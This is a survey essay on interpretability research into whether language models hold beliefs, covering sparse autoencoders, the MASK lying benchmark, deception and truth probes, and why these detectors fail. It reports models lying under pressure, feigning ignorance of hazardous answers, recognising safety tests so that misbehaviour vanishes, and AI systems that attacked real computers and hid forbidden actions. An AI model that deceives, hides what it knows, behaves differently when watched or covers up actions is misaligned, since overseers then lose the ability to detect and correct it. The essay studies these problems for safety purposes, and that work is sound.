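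Later work on Haiku did examine attention, and a question about belief arose in the process. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. One explanation they considered was that the model now actually thought the wrong answer was correct. They found that features for harm, together with a feature for refusal, reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent. The researchers could therefore explain the errors, and largely undo them, in terms of how the model selects an option. This leaves open whether the model still took the correct answer to be true when it chose the other one, which matters to anyone worried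 about deception.

### What sparse autoencoders delivered

Circuit tracing needs good features, and in 2024 sparse autoencoders looked like the way to get them. That year, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* presented a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main commercial models. The best-known feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

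Researchers questioned early on how much these dictionaries left out. One test is to replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in a comment thread titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers made the damage look smaller by reporting it as a plain difference in prediction loss. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed in a reply, but warned that converting loss into computing power is hard to do well.

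Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team learned little from improving the reconstructions, since nobody could say how small the error had to be, and far more from trying the method on practical tasks. The team had expected a probe that reads a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because its features would be easier to interpret, but this was mostly wrong. In the main test, published in March 2025, the researchers trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in one set of users' messages and tried them on others, including attempts to trick the model into complying. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect and the autoencoder probe was clearly worse. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.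 Autoencoders did similarly badly when used for unlearning.

Autoencoder features also disappointed in Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they did no better than a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0 percent, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the steering direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

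These results are evidence against using an autoencoder in place of a probe when researchers already know what they are looking for, but not against studying representations, since the more successful probe also used them. Google DeepMind gave autoencoder research a lower priority but still considers the method powerful for discovery. For example, researchers have used it to find features that distinguish people and places a model can recall facts about from those it can't.

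OpenAI also uses autoencoders for discovery. Its researchers compared misaligned answers with acceptable ones, ranked the features by how much more they contributed to the misaligned answers, and inspected the top hundred. Many related to misalignment, and the words closest to them included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". Few people would have thought to build a labelled data set for hypocrisy. The researchers then steered the model with each feature to test whether it affected the behaviour. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls the autoencoder a valuable tool and extends it to whole turns of a conversation.

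Anthropic has also reported negative results for interpretability tools that it uses to assess new models. It cautions that its test used questions anyone could answer by rerunning the model, whereas in practice it uses the tools when no such check is available. This caveat is fair, but it also means that the tools are hardest to verify where people rely on them.

Some researchers now doubt the original reason for building autoencoders, which was that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence, much of which came from the image model InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language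 models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the companion study, however, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

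### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change in its post. The team had been trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, and now works on whatever seems most likely to help make advanced AI safe. The researchers say that progress towards the older goal, both their own and other people's, had disappointed them. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and the models' backup components make causal tests harder to interpret. Most existing methods also work poorly on long chains of reasoning and models that act over many steps. Meanwhile, models had started to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested.

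Under the new approach, a project needs a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and researchers try the simplest method first, even if that is just reading the model's written reasoning. The task can be about understanding, as in one exercise the team cites, where researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop. Its argument is about how to choose problems and measure progress, and it would apply equally to projects on representations and on beliefs.

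In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and that asking for research to be useful within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The DeepMind team does allow research that starts from curiosity, but probably not enough to satisfy the critic, since it aims for about two weeks of exploration before looking for a task to test the results on.

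Anthropic described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that will "characterize model cognition at different levels of abstraction". Anthropic has recently published studies of emotion concepts and of a "workspace" where Claude holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. It has also built a tool that describes activations in sentences, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026).

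One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way of catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may increasingly have to inspect activations. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents need to be investigated. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That may well include whether the model took something to be true, for instance that it was in a test. But Lindsey presents the need for these investigations as a reason to invest in interpretability, and doesn't argue that researchers should therefore study beliefs instead of representations.

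## Why do some researchers look for beliefs instead?

A list of the features that were active when a model covered up a forbidden action may do little to explain why it did so. Features for "test", "shutdown" and "log file" could be active in a model that believes it is being tested, in one that wants the test to end, and in one that is only summarising an article about testing. Chalmers argues that distinguishing these cases requires identifying propositional attitudes, such as believing that this is a test or wanting it to end. He calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability.

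### Chalmers's argument

The argument comes down to four steps:

1. To understand and predict what an AI system does, people need to know its goals and its picture of the world.
2. The concepts active in a system don't settle which proposition it represents.
3. A proposition doesn't settle which attitude the system has towards it.
4. People therefore need to know the concepts, the proposition they form, and the attitude.

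Chalmers illustrates the difference between concepts and propositions with a system that has one active feature for killing and another for human beings. These two features fit an instruction to kill people, but they fit an instruction not to kill them equally well. Adding a feature for "not" isn't enough to identify the proposition, because what the "not" applies to also matters. The same features could be active for "Oslo is in Norway, not Sweden" and "Oslo is in Sweden, not Norway".

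A sparse autoencoder could in principle have a feature for a whole proposition, and Chalmers mentions a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. But there are too many propositions for each to have its own feature. A thousand people and 200 countries already give 200,000 propositions about who lives where, and 170 relations of that size would use up all 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary for that model. The model would have to build propositions out of parts, and Chalmers cites evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that models do this. When a text says that Greg lives in Italy, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" take on matching values in one part of the activation space, and a researcher who reads these values along with the concepts can recover the proposition. Lists of concepts therefore leave out propositions, but researchers who study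 how representations combine can recover them without asking what the model believes.

Identifying a system's attitude to a proposition is harder than identifying the proposition. Suppose a system that assesses loan applications represents that members of a certain group are often refused loans. This could be a belief, which may simply be accurate, a goal, which would be discrimination, or a supposition used to work out what a new rule would do. The activations could distinguish these attitudes. Chalmers allows that a feature might stand for a goal or for uncertainty and combine with a proposition, though in early 2025 he saw no clear evidence of this in published work. The labels people give to features are a poor guide to attitudes. Claude 3 Sonnet's "sycophancy" feature was active when the model flattered people, but a model can flatter somebody without having the concept of flattery,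 let alone the goal. If researchers found a feature that marked propositions as believed, and showed that it worked that way, they would have found a belief-like state. Studying richer features would then be a way of doing propositional interpretability rather than an objection to it.

The claim that prediction needs attitudes is the easiest to dispute. Circuit tracing explained Haiku's answers about Dallas without anyone having to decide what the model believed. Chalmers concedes that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better. He thinks explanations by beliefs and goals are worth having anyway, because people can follow them, and because they give a system's reasons and bring out patterns that an algorithmic account misses. This is weaker than saying that people need them. It is also more plausible, given that a circuit graph takes hours to analyse and covers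 a single prompt. (Whether belief is the wrong category for AI altogether is a separate dispute.)

### What a belief is good for

Suppose an AI travel agent believes that a museum in Oslo is closed on Mondays. To please a tourist, it will book the visit for another day, but if the museum asks it to schedule repairs, it will choose a Monday. Researchers who know both the agent's belief and its goal can predict what it will do, even for goals nobody has tried yet. Twenty statements are enough to describe ten beliefs and ten goals, which could be combined to make up to a hundred predictions. Chalmers thinks this connection between beliefs, goals and behaviour is probably part of what believing and desiring are.

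*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets you predict the third. In one example, Gemini gets confused because it thinks a programmer's project uses virtualenv, a tool for managing Python software, when the project uses another tool, Poetry. The programmer can check this belief against the project's files, see that it is false, and correct it in the next prompt. The correction wouldn't have helped if Gemini's goal had been to promote virtualenv.

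The triad is easier to apply to a dog than to a language model. We know that dogs want food, so where a dog looks for food shows where it thinks the food is. With a language model, as Smith and colleagues point out, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs change more readily with the context. A model that only converses also takes no action besides producing text, so no separate action can reveal that it doesn't believe what it says.

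### Lying and error

Beliefs matter most obviously for lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, made with the intent that somebody should believe S. Inaccuracy is having a false belief. Suppose someone asks a model which country Oslo is in, and the model intends its answer to be believed:

| Model's belief | Model's answer | Is the belief an error? | Is the answer a lie? |
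|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Norway | No | No |
| Norway | Sweden | No | Yes |
| Sweden | Sweden | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Norway | Yes | Yes |

Someone who only checked the answers against an atlas would mark both answers of "Sweden" wrong, though only one is a lie, and would miss the lie that happens to be true. Lies and false beliefs also need different remedies. Better information can correct a false belief, but it won't help with a model that lies about where Oslo is despite knowing the answer. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model could seem to become more honest just by learning more facts.

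### MASK: ask first, then apply pressure

The MASK benchmark measures lying without looking inside the model. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", and a prompt that gives the model a reason to fill the blank falsely. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure these prompts apply, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier lie.

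To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it the same question neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then works out how each answer would complete the statement being tested, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief. If the two differ, MASK counts the answer given under pressure as a lie. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief go into separate categories.

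Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent, the lowest of the ten rates the researchers list. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring may partly explain the lower honesty scores. A model can't count as lying unless it has a consistent belief, and the researchers found that larger models answered more consistently, so they could be counted as lying in more cases. Even so, a test that only compared answers with the facts could not have shown that accuracy rose with computing power while honesty fell.

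Two checks support the labels. People labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4 percent of the time. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been truthful, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases. But MASK doesn't measure the intent to mislead, though its designers tried to build that intent into the scenarios. It also doesn't always measure belief. In one of the six categories, the prompt supplies the fact, for instance that a company recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and the researchers assume the model believes it.

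### Deception probes: find the direction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used a different method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), working with Llama 3.3 70B. They put each simple factual statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They cut off the end of each statement, saved the activations at the remaining tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict which instruction had come before.

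The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't use its words or its truth to tell them apart. It can only use whatever the instruction changed, which could be an intention to deceive or a trace of having read the word "dishonest". The researchers never establish what the model believes. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over the response's tokens, and they set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary, harmless answers.

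The first results were excellent. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception that weren't in its training data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of role-play stories, the probe caught 96 percent of deceptive responses at the 1 percent threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which had set the threshold from single tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the figure fell to 73.2 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the correction doesn't affect it.

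### What later tests found

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on seven data sets, with 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models had generated. On most of the data sets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than chance at the 1 percent threshold. *Liars' Bench* counts a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when the model has no reason to lie. A 2026 lie-detection competition used the same definition, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*.

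The probes did worst when a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it had elsewhere shown it could answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.12 for the benchmark's probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at a later layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the 1 percent threshold. The text of the answers is little help in telling lies from honest answers, because Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." 78 times when it knew the answer and 112 times when it did not.

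Al Zami and colleagues therefore tried to find a direction for knowing. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. After every question they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, and then subtracted one average activation from the other:

v = mean(a | answer known) − mean(a | answer unknowable)

This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. Directions derived from deceptive and honest role-play mostly responded to the wording of a denial. When the wording was identical, the three main versions of these directions separated lies from honest denials no better than random directions did on Llama and Qwen.

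This is modest evidence for looking at what the model knows before asking whether it is deceiving anyone. However, the two sets of questions differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. The researchers then wrote matched pairs of questions, which lowered that figure to 86 percent. The direction built from these pairs met all 11 criteria they had set beforehand. Neither approach is reliable yet. With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of a data set's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.

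The instruction-trained probe also fails in role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which wrote half of them as an ordinary assistant and half as a character with false views, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant said, which leaves open whether the character's view could be the model's own. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

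In another test they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and 1 means that the probe ranked every true answer above every false one:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
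|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions seems to have learned something closer to disobedience than deception. Breaking an instruction and saying something false occur together in much of a model's training, because developers train it to be honest. The probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?" did well on the bracket test but badly when each answer followed its own prompt.

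The new probe was trained on elementary true and false statements and on cases where the prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the brackets is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to separate truth from obedience. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because it had seen none of them in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar remedy, in which truth probes trained on both obedient and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 in a setting where probes trained only on obedient ones scored near zero. Both results came from training probes on truth, which raises the question of what such probes detect.

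In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance to the choice of instructions. A single improved probe raised the area under the curve by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. They conclude that developers should build probes for particular threats. They also think the instructions capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content. If so, the probes detect a propositional attitude, but it is an intention rather than a belief.

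### Who decides what counts as deception?

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To label a response as deceptive by this definition, researchers have to determine what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Testing a probe therefore requires measuring the model's beliefs, even if training it may not.

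Apparent deception may be a reflex. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may then mislead Alice without intending to, as a stick insect misleads a bird. To test whether the deception is intentional, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about Alice and see whether its answers change accordingly.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks the agent whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of someone who would write such a prompt, it very often answered "AI safety researcher".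 If the model was playing a part, its false answer may not have been a lie, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. The researchers add, however, that a model may not think about how realistic a prompt is until asked.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. With most MASK prompts, a single message telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop a false claim. Telling Gemini "Pretend you are Qwen" also didn't have the same effect as telling it "You are Qwen." If the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. MASK's method would count it as a lie, because it takes the belief from a neutral conversation and assumes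 that the model still has it under pressure. Ren and colleagues knew of this risk and excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but the Qwen case suggests that a prompt can change a belief without offering any.

Researchers could drop intent and look only for statements the model knows to be false, as Liars' Bench does. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, partly because such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes when it makes the statement. If a model says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure, the contradiction alone doesn't show which answer it believed when it gave the second one.

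The labels have proved unreliable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings by recording a model's neutral answer and then applying pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the apparent lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The team then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, and that in others the role had changed the model's belief, in which case the detector learned to recognise a change of context. They also consider that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. Cooney and colleagues found doubtful labels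 in part of Liars' Bench as well. Their automated check, which used a language model without the usual refusals, contradicted the labels on 34 percent of the answers marked as lies in one data set and 13 percent of those marked as honest.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hide something and checking that each believed it. One of them assumes every user is female. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but when a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it says it has no information. It mentions the user's gender in its written reasoning both times. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the model uses the information in a task that isn't about the user's gender. On new tasks like this, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender in 78 percent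 of cases.

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies, but only 0.52 on these models. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.) It was also at chance when the original model merely had instructions to keep the user's gender secret, so the extra training didn't cause the failure. A probe that reads the activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

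That advantage raises a circular problem that Smith and colleagues had already described. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie, so their test cases will tend to be lies they can detect. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which this problem affects very differently. The weaker hope is that a detector will be one auditing tool among several. Researchers can judge such a detector by whether it helps catch a known misbehaviour, such as inventing citations, without settling what the model believed. The stronger hope is that a detector will support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95 percent. Cooney and colleagues think current methods are nowhere near good enough for this.

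## Does a model keep track of what is true?

An internal state that marked statements as true or false would make it much easier to tell whether a model believes what it says. Researchers have looked for such a state since at least 2022. They have mostly looked for a truth direction, which is a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

### Early probes and the word "not"

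Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes in 2023. They assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, and ran them through Facebook's OPT-6.7B. The false ones included "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Their probe was a small neural network that used the model's activations to predict whether each statement was true. To check that it hadn't merely learned facts about animals or cities, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it did well.

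Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B, a larger model from Meta. (The two philosophers later proposed the four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.) Their probes also did well, with accuracies from 69 to 97 percent depending on the subject and the layer. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from 81–83 percent to 37–41 percent.

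Guessing would have given about 50 percent accuracy. A probe that does worse than that is still picking up something in the activations, but adding "not" to a statement doesn't reverse it the way it reverses the statement's truth. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60 percent.

The probes might have picked up how likely the wording is. After "Oslo is not in", a language model may still give "Norway" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured this effect in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation between being true and being probable was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for the same statements with "not".

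Negation therefore separates several kinds of probe that look alike on ordinary sentences:

| Sentence | True? | Score from a truth probe | Score from a probe for likely wording | Score from a probe for the absence of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | Yes | High | High | High |
| Oslo is in Sweden | No | Low | Low | High |
| Oslo is not in Norway | No | Low | High | Low |
| Oslo is not in Sweden | Yes | High | Low | Low |

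The truth probe and the likely-wording probe give the same answers on the first two sentences, so testing more affirmative sentences like these could not distinguish them. They give opposite answers on the last two, and a probe that tracked only likely wording would get both wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were right more often than that, so likely wording can't be the whole explanation.

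### Consistency instead of labels

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs labelled statements, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has three steps:

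1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Is Oslo in Norway? Yes" and "Is Oslo in Norway? No", and save the model's activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and the average "No" activation from the others. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the first text a probability p₊ and the second a probability p₋, so as to make this loss small:

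loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second part penalises a probe that gives neither text a low probability. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed at about 83 percent,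 so the CCS probe had found something other than the answer the model was about to give.

The loss doesn't require that something to be knowledge, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question mentions a city beginning with O and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with

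p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero. This probe would answer "yes" to every question about Oslo, including whether it is in Sweden. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to compute this feature, or might never learn it in training.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by asking Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and in many runs its probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probe learned her opinion instead of the review's. That result is less damaging because the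 prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion, unlike the random words, was a good guide to the model's next word.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the assumption in step 2 that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. It could be something else. Step 2 also sometimes fails to remove the first difference. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to plain statements and their negations in LLaMA-30B, accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had become the probe in the last column of the table.

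They also point out that CCS scores couldn't be credences even if the method found the right direction. A probe that gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation can lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however confident the model is.

A more recent control replaces "not" with a meaningless string, as in "Oslo is ttt in Norway". If a probe responds to "ttt" as it does to "not", it is detecting an extra word rather than negation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies this control to 16 models, using harmful and harmless claims about social groups. In models that separated the two kinds of claim well, the meaningless string worsened the probe's consistency scores, as it should if the probe depended on the meaning of "not". The scores did not worsen in this way in the other models.

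### Two directions

Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data but chose it more carefully. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with their negations or opposites, and studied three LLaMA-2 models. They first used patching to find which activations to study. They ran a model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". This moved the model towards "TRUE" when the activations came from the city's name, the end of the prompt, or the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The last word and the full stop are where one would expect a judgement about the whole statement.

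Probes trained on activations at the full stop generalised well in the two larger models. Some, trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. To test whether the probes were only detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text whose last word was either the model's most likely prediction or its hundredth most likely. These probes worked on data sets where true statements were also the probable ones, but did worse than chance where they were not. The activations in these models contain information about truth beyond how probable the text is.

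They then tested whether the model uses the truth direction, which they computed as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Adding it to false statements about Spanish words moved LLaMA-2-13B 85 percent of the way to treating them as true, and subtracting it from true statements moved the model 97 percent of the way to treating them as false. This is weaker evidence that the model uses truth than it appears, because the direction from the likely and unlikely texts also had effects of 70 and 54 percent, and truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these statements. Steering the negated statements would have been a better test of whether the model was using truth or probability.

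In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated along the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave an account of why negation had caused so much trouble. They described the activation for a statement as a sum:

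a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds. The direction t_P also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not". Leaving out μ, the four Oslo sentences become:

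- Oslo is in Norway: t_G + t_P
- Oslo is in Sweden: −t_G − t_P
- Oslo is not in Norway: −t_G + t_P
- Oslo is not in Sweden: t_G − t_P

The t_P term is positive in both sentences about Norway and negative in both about Sweden. It behaves like the likely-wording probe, or like a record that Oslo and Norway are associated.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences has no reason to prefer t_G to t_P, and will tend to learn their sum. Its score for "Oslo is not in Sweden" is then

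(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 3, the score is 4 − 9 = −5, and the probe marks a true sentence as false. This could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance, although theirs weren't linear. The formula also fits Marks and Tegmark's results across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in the middle layers and the same in later ones. This would happen if t_P starts out longer than t_G and ends up shorter.

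Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers isolate t_G. When *Social Priors* (2026) did this in Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, t_G ranked every true statement above every false one, both among affirmative sentences and among negated ones. Simple negation is no longer a serious obstacle for truth probes in capable models if the training data includes it.

### All four standards at once

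These experiments mostly tested accuracy, along with parts of the other standards. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data also produced directions that worked across subjects.

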